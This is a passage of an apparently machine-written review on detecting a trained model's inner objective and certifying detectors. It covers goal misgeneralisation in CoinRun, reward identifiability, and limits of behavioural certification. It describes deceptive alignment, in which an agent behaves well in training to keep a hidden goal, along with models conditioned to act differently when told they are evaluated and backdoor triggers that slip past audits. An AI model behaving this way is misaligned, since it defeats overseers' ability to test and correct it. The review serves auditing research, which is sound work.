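# Detecting a model's inner objective and certifying the detector

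## Inner objectives, detectors and certificates

A trained machine-learning model may pursue a goal that differs from the one its developers trained it on. Researchers call this goal the model's inner objective. Developers choose a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often billions of them, until the outputs score well. Training keeps whatever internal machinery produces good scores. If that machinery contains a goal, no engineer chose it and it isn't recorded anywhere. Researchers have built detectors, which are procedures that examine a model and report its objective. Detectors are hard to verify because anyone who needs one doesn't already know the objective, and so has nothing to check the report against.

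### Objectives inside and outside the model

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied most of the vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on how the system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser, because the search happened when somebody designed it and not inside the cap.

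A training algorithm is an optimiser in this sense, and the reward or loss it optimises is the *base objective*. The trained model could be an optimiser too. For instance, a network might predict the outcomes of several plans and output the best one. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" being their opposite of "meta"), and the objective its search serves is the mesa-objective, or *inner objective*. Many models have no inner objective. An image classifier, for example, generally reaches a low error rate without searching for anything.

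The *behavioural objective* is the objective that a model's behaviour appears to serve. Formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, whose objective is to behave like a bottle cap. Finding one is therefore not evidence that a model runs a search internally. The same behaviour also often fits several objectives.

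Why doesn't a high training score settle the matter? Take an agent that learns to navigate mazes, with a reward for reaching a door, and suppose that every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent might head for either. If it heads for the red objects, it is *pseudo-aligned*: its inner objective agrees with the base objective on the training data and parts from it elsewhere. More training on red doors won't help, and the way Hubinger and colleagues write the process down makes the reason visible:

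$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, which maps situations to actions. The formula assumes that the model acts optimally according to its inner objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Training selects parameters by how well the policy scores on $O_{\text{base}}$. The inner objective shapes the policy, but training doesn't score it directly, so training can't distinguish between two inner objectives that lead to the same policy on the training data, even when the score is high.

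Training can fail to distinguish two objectives even when the data show which one is rewarded. Suppose a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. A model that maximises button presses and a model that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The ten-second delay before the reward shows that it depends on the lamp, but training selects on outputs, and both models produce the same outputs.

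*Deceptive alignment* is the worse possibility. In a toy example from the same work, an agent on a small grid earns reward at corner A, but its inner objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are two training episodes, then three after training has ended. If the agent goes to B during training, the training algorithm rewrites its objective, and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A twice, its objective survives and it can reach B three times. The agent therefore best serves its wrong objective by behaving perfectly in training. For this to happen, the model's objective must extend across parameter updates, the model must represent that training selects for some base objective (and roughly which one), and it must expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and had no trained example.

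### The coin agent

Two years later, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) demonstrated something similar in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They showed agents that kept their skills in a new environment but pursued the wrong goal there, and believed these were the first explicit demonstrations of this behavior. The work later appeared at ICML as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

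Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route. The team trained an agent for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right end. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward in training.

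Then they put the coin in random, reachable places. The agent still navigated the levels competently, but it mostly ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end, touching the coin only when it was in the way.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, put numbers on this in a replication with the same amount of training. Over 50,000 levels with moved coins, their agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. That sounds like an agent with at least some interest in coins, until one compares it with a dumb baseline that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. The baseline got the coin 55.50% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the remaining 3.63 points came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also watched it play, and found it jumping endlessly against the right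 wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (Their success rate differs a good deal from the original one. An author of the original confirmed that the two teams used different baselines.)

The agent's objective could be "reach the end wall" rather than "go right", so Koch and colleagues tested which description fits. Their training method produces a policy, which selects actions, and a "critic", which estimates future reward. Across 950 game images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. If the policy followed the critic's estimates, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The critic's estimates therefore track the wall while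 the policy moves the agent right, and neither depends on the coin. Inferring the agent's objective from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

The failure is also easy to train away, if one knows about it. When Koch and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels, the agent skipped the coin in a smaller share of runs as the percentage rose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to produce an agent that collects coins placed anywhere. Researchers can therefore train one agent that seeks the coin and another that ignores it, and the two look much the same on ordinary levels.

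It is less clear what goes on inside such networks. *Understanding RL Vision* describes a CoinRun network that failed only about 1 in 200 ordinary levels, and whose value estimate drew on coins, obstacles and enemies. In contrast, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that their CoinRun agent's internal state apparently doesn't represent the coin at all. They trained a helper to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert on levels with moved coins. Given the raw image, the helper called in the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. Given only the agent's internal features, it called in the expert *less* often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). The two findings needn't conflict, since the networks and versions of the game differ, but examining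 a network's internals on ordinary levels is clearly an unreliable way to predict what happens once the coin moves.

Koch and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Nobody has shown that the coin agent searches over plans, so "go right" is its behavioural objective, and whether it has an inner objective is still open. The example is still good to reason with because the correct answer is unusually easy to see.

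### A true verdict and a trustworthy detector

A *detector* is any procedure that takes a model and returns a claim about its inner objective, called the *verdict*. A *label* is the independently known true answer for a model, used to score the verdict. A *certificate* is checkable evidence that the verdict is correct, under stated assumptions. A certificate is *label-free* if an auditor can compute it without knowing the true inner objective of any model it covers.

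Two claims are easy to run together here. Write $O(M)$ for the true objective of model $M$ and $D(M)$ for the detector's verdict on it. "This model pursues objective $o$" is a claim about one model:

$$O(M) = o$$

"This detector is right about models of this kind with at least a stated probability" is a claim about the detector and a whole population $P$ of models:

$$\Pr_{M \sim P}\left[D(M) = O(M)\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

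The coin agent shows the difference between a correct verdict and evidence that a detector works. Suppose a crude detector records which way an agent mostly moves over a thousand ordinary levels and reports that direction as the agent's objective. (Behavioural objectives stand in for inner ones here.) It returns "go right" for the coin-ignoring agent, which is true. It also returns "go right" for the coin-seeking agent, which is false, because the coin is on the right in ordinary levels. Since the detector gives the same output for both agents, its correct verdict on the coin-ignoring one is no evidence that it can tell them apart.

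A single success is also weak evidence that a better detector is accurate. If it gets all $n$ models right, and they were drawn independently from $P$, we can claim with 95% confidence only that its accuracy is at least $0.05^{1/n}$. That bound is 5% after one model and about 74% after ten. Claiming at least 95% accuracy takes 59 labeled models without an error.

Labelled examples for testing a detector are scarce. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that, for the related task of detecting strategic deception, researchers currently lack examples they could confidently label as deceptive or honest. Researchers usually work around the lack of labels by planting an objective in a model. Even in toy games, an agent's true objective can be hard to define. Koch and colleagues also trained an agent that earned reward for opening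 chests and ended up hoarding keys. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) revisits that game and reports difficulty in defining the agent's substitute goal. It instead counts the keys the agent carries and treats more than three as a sign of hoarding, because at most three chests are in reach.

The population $P$ matters as much as the labels. *SIFT* (2026) studies detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning reflects its actual computation. It presents a theorem that a detector's accuracy does not bound how stable its judgments are when irrelevant features change. A detector's score on small game-playing agents would not automatically carry over to other populations.

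Other fields avoid the label problem by making each answer checkable. *AlchemQ* (2026), a program that simplifies quantum circuits, produces a certificate with each result that the new circuit is equivalent to the old one. A separate verifier checks the certificate, so nobody has to trust the optimiser, prove that it always works, or know the best circuit beforehand. But this check relies on an exact definition of circuit equivalence. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that verification methods were hard to apply to mesa-optimisation because nobody had a formal specification of optimisation.

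### Soundness and completeness

A certificate can fail by approving a false verdict or by withholding approval from a true one. Research on neural-network verification calls avoiding the first error *soundness* and avoiding the second *completeness*. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a verifier returns one of three results: the property holds, the network violates it, or the answer is unknown. The verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the result is "holds", and complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that isn't there. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) likewise describes a sound verifier as one that misses no violations but may raise false alarms.

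A method that certifies nothing is perfectly sound, and one that certifies everything is perfectly complete, but it is harder to get some of both. A plausible test might certify that an agent pursues the coin if it beats the go-right baseline on levels with moved coins. The standard agent of Armstrong and colleagues passes, 59.13% to 55.50%, and luck doesn't explain the gap, since the sampling error on its score over 50,000 levels is only about 0.2 points. Yet that certificate is false, so the test is unsound. If the test instead requires a score of 90%, the standard agent fails. But the same team also built an agent that did turn back for coins, after their algorithm generated two candidate reward functions and a human picked the right one. The stricter test is incomplete because this agent fails too, having got the coin only 71.70% of the time.

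Soundness also depends on the stated assumptions. A proof can hold for a network computed at full numerical precision but fail for the same network as deployed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this gap to construct cases that mislead every sound verifier known to its authors.

Completeness is the better of the two properties to give up. Failing to certify a good model wastes a developer's time and loses a usable model, while a false assurance puts a model with the wrong objective into service. Completeness may also be impossible. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) treats agents as arbitrary computer programs and defines a certification method as a procedure that lists only agents that are safe on some fixed input. Under mild conditions on which programs count as dangerous, every such method misses some safe agent that always halts. A method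 that missed none would yield a complete list of the safe agents that always halt, which no program can produce. The theorem concerns safety and arbitrary programs, so it doesn't transfer directly to inner objectives in neural networks of a fixed size. It also allows a method that certifies many safe agents and no unsafe ones.

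## What evidence can and cannot fix an objective

A detector's verdict can be right only if there is a fact about the model for it to match. Knowing that the verdict is right also requires evidence that rules out the rival verdicts. Neither condition is easy to meet, and some of the obstacles would remain even if auditors could run unlimited tests.

### When does a model have an inner objective?

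Under the strict definition from Hubinger and colleagues, an inner objective is an explicit goal that guides the model's own search. This definition could apply to more than game-playing agents. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends the idea to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one trained to predict the next word, because searching for a good answer can work better than memorising one for every situation. The detector then has a definite target, the stored goal that guides the search.

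But a system can search without storing its preferences anywhere convenient. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* uses the example of a chess machine that looks ahead through a tree of moves. The machine "knows" that one move is better than another, in the sense that it reliably picks the better one, but no single fact about the algorithm holds that knowledge. It comes out of running the search. (A hand-written chess program does have a scoring function that a programmer could point to. A trained network comes with no such signpost.)

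We can describe the same system at two levels. An *intentional* description attributes beliefs, desires and goals to it, while an *algorithmic* description states how it computes its outputs. Detection is easier when one internal variable corresponds to one intentional state, as with the "refusal direction" in some language models, a pattern of activity that reliably makes the model decline a request. But a goal might instead consist of many simpler states, or exist in several redundant copies that different phrasings of a question activate. It might also be tacit, like a glider in Conway's Game of Life, a shape that travels steadily across the grid although the rules specify only how individual cells change. A detector that reads one variable would miss the other copies of a redundant goal and would find nothing if the goal were tacit. The essay concerns strategic deception, but the same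 problem applies to objectives because they are also intentional states.

A network might also contain no general search, only a set of habits that different situations trigger. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner describe human values roughly this way in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). A game agent could have one habit for climbing ladders, another for dodging monsters and a third for running right in open space. Under the strict definition it has no inner objective, but it can still do harm, so a detector that returns "none" doesn't help the developer much. A list of objectives, each with the context in which it applies, would be more useful. But such a list can grow until it merely restates the model's behaviour situation by situation. A list like that can be made to fit any model perfectly, and it predicts nothing about a new situation.

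One could instead ignore the model's internal workings and define its objective as whatever it would pursue under every possible change to its environment. This is the behavioural objective with unlimited data. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an experimenter who can change an environment's rules at will, and who sees the agent's optimal policy each time, can recover a reward function on states up to rescaling and adding a constant. The result requires a fixed, finite set of states and actions, and an agent that never makes mistakes. But real agents do make mistakes. A person may plan their whole life around being happy and still do things that reliably make them miserable, so that no sensible reward function fits everything they do. The behavioural definition would then miss the goal of their planning, even with unlimited data.

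Even once we have a definition, it is unclear how finely to describe a goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss a mouse that walks through a grid towards some cheese. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not still go if it could only eat the cheese later. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it walks, so that random wandering and determined pursuit look the same. An existing measure of goal-directedness assigns zero to any goal that the agent can't affect, but they reply that what counts as "affecting" a goal depends on how one sets up the formal model. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

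That conclusion seems stronger than the examples warrant. Many of their questions about the mouse could be tested by swapping the cheese, moving it or delaying the meal. Koch and colleagues settled a question of this kind when they let the coin agent run through the end wall. It is still true that a verdict identifies an objective only to some level of detail, and that no finite set of experiments will narrow it to a single description.

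Which definition to use depends on what one needs to find out. A developer who wants to predict a model's conduct in a new setting needs only a good behavioural objective, even if the model's internal machinery consists only of habits. Someone worried about deceptive alignment needs to know about the machinery itself, because a deceptive model would also behave well in training.

### Separating goals from beliefs and mistakes

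Even if we settle on a definition of an objective, behaviour depends on what an agent believes as well as what it wants, which limits what an observer can infer.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give a medical example in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. An AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximise a patient outcome, which blood pressure also influences. It has learned exactly how each treatment affects blood pressure and the outcome in ordinary patients. It then meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Two causal models of the body agree on everything observed so far. Under one, the new patients do well 80% of the time on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0. Under the other, they do well 40% of the time on treatment 1 and 80% on treatment 0. The AI's past behaviour doesn't reveal which model it has learned, so an observer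 can't predict which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

In this example, the goal is fixed and the observer knows it. If the observer didn't know the goal either, the AI's choice of treatment 0 would have two possible explanations. The AI could be aiming for good outcomes using the second causal model, or aiming for something else using the first.

Observed behaviour can still be informative, and Bellot and colleagues derive a condition, computable from it, for when an observer can rule out at least one choice in the changed environment. The condition is easier to satisfy if the new circumstances were already common in the old data. For the medical AI, the observer can only conclude that its expected advantage from treatment 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.8, which rules out neither treatment. This analysis assumes that the AI's beliefs about its training environment are accurate and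 that it chooses optimally given those beliefs.

We can infer much more from an agent's behaviour if its goal is given. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel showing that an algorithm can extract an agent's predictive model of its environment from its policy alone, if the agent can pursue a large family of multi-step goals. For goals that chain $n$ sub-goals, the error in each extracted probability shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Recovering both the goal and the model from behaviour is impossible without further assumptions, because many pairings of the two lead to the same behaviour.

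Mistakes create an even worse ambiguity. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann worked this out in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward function $R$, which records what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions. The observer sees only the resulting policy:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. For example, an agent that always walks to a goal square could be a rational agent that wants to get there, an anti-rational agent that hates the square and always picks its worst option, or an agent that wants nothing and walks there out of habit.

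Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these alternatives, even though they seem silly. If complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates an explanation, the alternatives are within a small constant of the simplest possible explanation. Once a program encodes the policy, a few more lines turn it into a rational agent that wants to do exactly what it does, or an anti-rational agent with the opposite preferences. A realistic account, with particular biases and preferences, will probably be longer.

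The theorem is compatible with inferring preferences, which people do every day using shared assumptions about what a mistake looks like. It shows that behaviour and simplicity can't supply those assumptions, so a detector needs assumptions from elsewhere, and its certificate should list them. With the coin agent, for example, somebody has to assume enough competence to rule out the possibility that it wants coins but is terrible at getting them.

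Access to a model's internals helps identify its objective, but less directly than one might hope. If an auditor finds one component that scores plans and another that picks the plan with the highest score, the anti-rational reading looks much less plausible. But a network could just as well give worse plans higher scores and pick the plan with the lowest, so an auditor who reads the scores without checking how the network uses them could get the sign of the objective wrong.

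### Different rewards, same choices

Now suppose that the agent has accurate beliefs, never makes a mistake, and lets us watch it in every environment. We still can't always recover its reward function. The classic reason is *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ as follows:

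$$R'(s,s') = R(s,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count. The agent receives a bonus when it enters a state with high potential and loses that bonus when it leaves.

Consider a chain of three states, S→M→G, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The original reward is 1 for entering G and 0 otherwise. Set $\Phi(M) = 0.5$ and $\Phi = 0$ elsewhere.

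| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S→M | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 |
| M→G | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Discounted total from S | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 |

The totals match. The agent does not value M for itself, although an observer who looked at the shaped rewards might conclude that it values M nearly as much as G. We can check this by adding a step back from M to S, which has a shaped reward of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A round trip from S to M and back therefore earns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by making it.

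By contrast, an agent that really values M gets 0.45 every time it enters M and 0.5 for entering G, with no penalty for leaving M. On the original chain, its rewards are identical to the shaped ones. Once it can step back, it can move between S and M forever and collect 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, which is more than the 0.9 from going to G. This one extra experiment therefore distinguishes valuing M from receiving a shaping bonus. However, no experiment on choices can distinguish the shaped reward from the original one, because the bonuses and deductions cancel along any path under any environment's rules, except for the potential at the start and a term at the end that vanishes over time. Amin and Singh's recovery result avoids this problem because their rewards depend on single states, while a shaped reward generally depends on both the state the agent leaves and the state it enters.

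In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) argue that when several reward functions fit the same data, whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is for. For each kind of data, they characterise the set of reward functions that would have produced it, and they treat the ambiguity as harmless if every function in that set gives the same answer for the intended use.

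An agent that picks better actions more often, by a fixed formula, reveals its reward function up to shaping and one other change, called $S'$-redistribution. Redistribution shifts reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal chance. A reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue has the same average as 0 for red and 1 for blue, so both produce the same behaviour. Shaping remains harmless in a new environment with the same discount factor, but redistribution does not. If the action now always leads to the red room, the first reward function gives it 1 and the second gives it 0.

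A detector therefore only needs to identify the right set of reward functions, narrow enough that every member gives the same answer to the developer's question. Reading the network's internals doesn't remove the need for a set, because the network may store either the original or the shaped numbers. A report of "0.45 for entering M" would be accurate about what is stored but misleading about the goal.

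### Tests that the model can recognise

So far the observer has had unlimited access to behaviour. In practice, auditors run a finite set of tests, and a model may be able to recognise them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls the resulting problem *normative indistinguishability*. His theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour on only a finite set of interaction histories.
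2. The model's policy may depend on a signal correlated with being under evaluation.
3. There are two different hypotheses about the model's alignment whose policies coincide on the tested histories and diverge elsewhere.

No test confined to those histories can therefore distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of each tested history is a product of factors that are the same under both hypotheses, so the distribution of test results is also the same.

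This is correct, but it depends almost entirely on assumption 3. Tests can't separate two models that behave identically on all of them. The important question is whether such pairs arise in practice, which is more plausible when models can recognise the tests as tests.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the point with a simulated grid that contains deadly lava tiles. Guardrails always surround the safe bridge in the tests, but are present only half of the time in deployment. One simulated agent always avoids the lava. Another avoids it when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Their failure rates were 0.009% and 0.008% over 100,000 test episodes, but 0.024% and 48.381% in deployment. An evaluator who removed some guardrails would have caught the second agent immediately, so the example is about tests that omit the condition that changes the agent's behavior.

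He also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output a "refuse" label when told in the system prompt that it was being evaluated and a "comply" label when told that it was deployed. After training on about 1,500 examples, the model switched labels perfectly on unseen questions. This shows that standard training can produce a conditional policy with few examples, but not that the model has a hidden objective, since it only learned to print one of two labels depending on the system prompt.

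In the follow-up test, with reworded announcements, the model gave 960 valid answers, of which 959 were "refuse". It chose the right label in 47.8% of them, but always refusing would have scored about the same, so the result is little evidence that the model recognised the context.

A more useful result for an auditor is a bound on how far behaviour can differ between testing and deployment. If $I$ is the information, in nats, that the model's observations carry about which of the two it is in, then the two distributions of actions differ by at most $\sqrt{2I}$ in total variation, the largest gap in the probability of any event. The gap is zero if the observations carry no such information, but it could be as large as 0.2 if they carry 0.02 nats, about 3% of a bit. Making tests hard to recognise therefore limits the difference in behaviour, but only on average, and a model that misbehaves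 on one deployment input in a million barely changes either $I$ or the total variation.

Santos-Grueiro thinks the theorem might not apply to an evaluator with access to the model's internals, provided that the two hypotheses produce different internal states on some of the histories examined. He doesn't claim that current interpretability tools can guarantee this. The condition can easily fail. If the part of the network responsible for the bad behaviour stays inactive during the tests, its activations may show nothing.

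### The number of examples

Auditors might be able to identify a model's objective by testing it on more examples. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) ask how many examples it takes to establish that a system computes exactly the intended function. Their "certificate" is a set of inputs with correct outputs that matches only one of the functions the system might compute. It is not label-free, because someone has to supply the correct outputs.

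Their sharpest result concerns threshold circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold. Take any function that a circuit of some fixed depth, at least two, can compute with $s$ gates. Now allow for the possibility that the circuit has one gate more. For any number $t$ of input bits, up to the full input length, a certificate then needs at least

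$$2^t$$

examples. The proof builds saboteurs. Pick $t$ input bits and a particular pattern for them, such as 0110. The extra gate checks for that pattern and, when it appears, overrides the output. Everywhere else the sabotaged circuit is perfect. There are $2^t$ patterns, each with its own sabotaged circuit, and no two of these circuits ever fail on the same input. One example can therefore rule out at most one of them. With 20 trigger bits, the certificate needs 1,048,576 examples.

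Some functions can be certified with a manageable number of examples when the auditor knows that the circuit has at most $s$ gates, but require exponentially many if it might have $s+1$. A similar theorem covers an idealised, limited-precision version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In this case, the saboteur needs one additional attention head, the component that moves information between positions, and six extra coordinates in the model's internal state.

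Accepting approximate correctness makes the number of examples manageable only if the auditor tolerates a fixed *fraction* of errors. Even a 1% error rate on 40-bit inputs allows about 11 billion mistakes. If the auditor allows only a modest absolute number of mistakes, the number of examples needed is exponential again.

These arguments assume the worst case, and training might never produce such models. To find out, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained 150 transformers to check binary addition for each of three number lengths. After the models had passed strict checks without an error, 1 of the 8-bit models, 10 of the 10-bit models and 44 of the 12-bit models still made mistakes on held-out sums. At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models failed on the same input. Ten well-chosen examples would expose them all, but random sampling would need 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set,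 to find all ten with 95% probability.

The experiment shows that rare, scattered errors occur without a saboteur, but not that trained models contain rival objectives. Anyone can compute the correct output for addition, but to check whether a model pursues objective $o$, somebody would first have to specify what such a model does on every input. Even a complete certificate would fix only the input-output function, so agents with the original and the shaped rewards on the S→M→G chain would both pass.

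The theorem restricts the auditor to examples, so it doesn't cover auditors who can inspect a model's internals. In the constructed circuits, the sabotage is a single gate with an enormous weight on the output, and anyone who could read the wiring would probably spot it. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether access to intermediate computations makes certification easy for trained networks.

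### Certificates computed from predictions

Developers often summarise a model's behaviour with statistics such as accuracy or calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its success rate). In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove a limit that applies to all prediction-side certificates, including these. They define such a certificate as anything that can be calculated from the joint distribution of inputs, correct answers and model outputs on the certification data.

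The proof requires one input feature, $v$, that is always zero in the certification data. Model $f$ gives $v$ no weight, and model $f'$ is identical except that it gives $v$ a large weight $W$. Since $W \times 0 = 0$, the two models make identical predictions on the certification data, so every prediction-side certificate is the same for both. In deployment $v$ is sometimes 1, and $f'$ then makes errors. In a numerical check with $W = 8$, accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41 as the feature became active. A second theorem covers features that are nearly always zero, where the certificates differ by an amount that shrinks as the feature is active less often.

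The title suggests certifying explanations instead. An explanation here is a profile of how sensitive the model's output is to each feature, and the certificate measures how far this profile is from a reference. The proof uses the good model's own profile as the reference, so that model scores a perfect 1. This is a serious obstacle for inner objectives, because nobody has a reference profile from a model known to have the right objective. Without one, the auditor learns that $f$ and $f'$ differ, but not which to trust.

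The paper's own experiments give mixed evidence. A text classifier was poisoned so that a rare planted cue would make it misjudge messages. The share of attacker messages it misjudged rose from 28% to 88%, while its accuracy on matching data improved from 0.73 to 0.89. The explanation profile drifted from 0.10 to 0.18, and the drift correlated with the attack's success. But the paper's limit for withholding a certificate is 0.20, so the poisoned model would still have passed.

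The explanation audit failed when Shakhovska and colleagues tried it on a language model. They planted a trigger phrase in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the attack success rate rose to 0.99 when a fifth of the examples in one class carried the trigger. The usual prediction-side certificate barely changed. The explanations barely changed either, because the method assigns credit to the words present in a text, and the clean texts used for the audit never contained the trigger. The researchers report this as a limit of their approach.

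To expose a hidden objective, an audit has to reach the dormant part of the model, either by finding an input that activates it or by reading it from the weights. Access to the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. In the simple construction, an auditor without access could expose $f'$ by feeding it an input with $v = 1$, while an auditor with full access to a language model can miss the trigger by looking only at what the network does on clean text. The weights determine what the model does with any given input, but reading an objective from them still requires assumptions about which parts are beliefs, goals or mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that those assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the model's behaviour.

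## How detectors of inner objectives work

Researchers building a detector have to guess whether an objective would show up in the model's choices, in its activations, or as a difference between the model and one they already trust. Depending on the guess, the detector returns a reward function, the position of an object such as cheese, a bulleted list or a ranking of prompts. None of these is itself an inner objective, so researchers still have to argue from the output to a conclusion about the model's objective.

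### Fitting a reward to behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning needs only a record of the situations an agent faced and what it did in each. The researcher picks a class of candidate reward functions and searches it for one that explains the record. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies the idea to language models and describes the maximum-margin method, which looks for a reward function under which the observed policy earns more total reward than any other policy.

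A Bayesian version doesn't commit to a single winner. It gives each candidate reward $R$ a probability and updates that probability on every action $a_t$ that the agent takes in a situation $s_t$:

$$P(R \mid \text{record}) \propto P(R)\prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

The last factor is the probability that an agent with reward $R$ would act as this one did. The researcher has to supply this probability, which requires the outside assumption about mistakes that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

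The coin agent shows how the update works. Suppose the candidates are "get the coin" and "go right", at even odds, and that 90% of the time the agent makes the move its reward favours. On ordinary levels both rewards favour the same move, so even a thousand levels leave the odds unchanged. In a new level with the coin on the agent's left and the end wall on its right, the rewards favour opposite moves. Each time the agent goes right, the odds on "go right" grow by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and after three such levels they are 729 to 1. The odds change only on levels where the candidate rewards favour different moves, so the researcher has to choose such levels. But an agent whose objective was to reach the end wall would also produce odds of 729 to 1 on "go right", because its true objective isn't among the candidates.

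*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses this approach in a three-stage audit of language models. The first stage infers a probability distribution over objectives from demonstrations, so an auditor can see how uncertain the inference is. The paper tests the audit on a model trained to be less toxic and in a helpfulness setting.

A longer list of candidates would help with the missing wall. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write candidate rewards as short programs and an evolutionary search to improve them against a set of expert trajectories. The output is code that a person can read and run. In tests on simulated robots, a grid world and Android phone tasks, the recovered rewards were good enough to train strong new agents. This is a sensible test of whether a reward works, but a weaker test of what the expert was after, since a shaped reward would train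 the same behaviour.

Being able to design new environments would help with that. But in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that Amin and Singh's recovery result requires perfect generalisation, among other conditions, and they doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions. They looked inside the model instead.

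### Searching inside the network

Arun Jose tried to locate an objective in a network's weights by changing the objective and seeing which weights moved. He trained a model on reward A long enough that its knowledge of the environment should have settled, then trained it on a different reward B in the same environment. If the model works out its actions each time from its knowledge and its objective, the second round should mostly alter the objective. The method didn't work because training can also alter the policy directly and change how the network stores its knowledge, and the difference in weights mixes all of these changes.

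He then ran the change backwards. Writing $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ for the weights after the two rounds, he built a model with the weights

$$\theta_A - (\theta_B - \theta_A) = 2\theta_A - \theta_B$$

and hoped that it would avoid whatever B rewards. Since the subtraction also damages the model's skills, he retrained it briefly on A and then looked for any lean against B. There was none. In hindsight, he had assumed that a reversed change in the weights would produce a reversed objective, and a network needn't work like that. He still thought it worth training copies on many unrelated rewards and averaging the changes, so that the irrelevant ones might cancel out. He also concluded that he should have worked out what an objective is before he went looking for one.

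In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) got further by studying the activations of a 3.5-million-parameter network from the team behind the coin agent. In training, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top-right 5×5 corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

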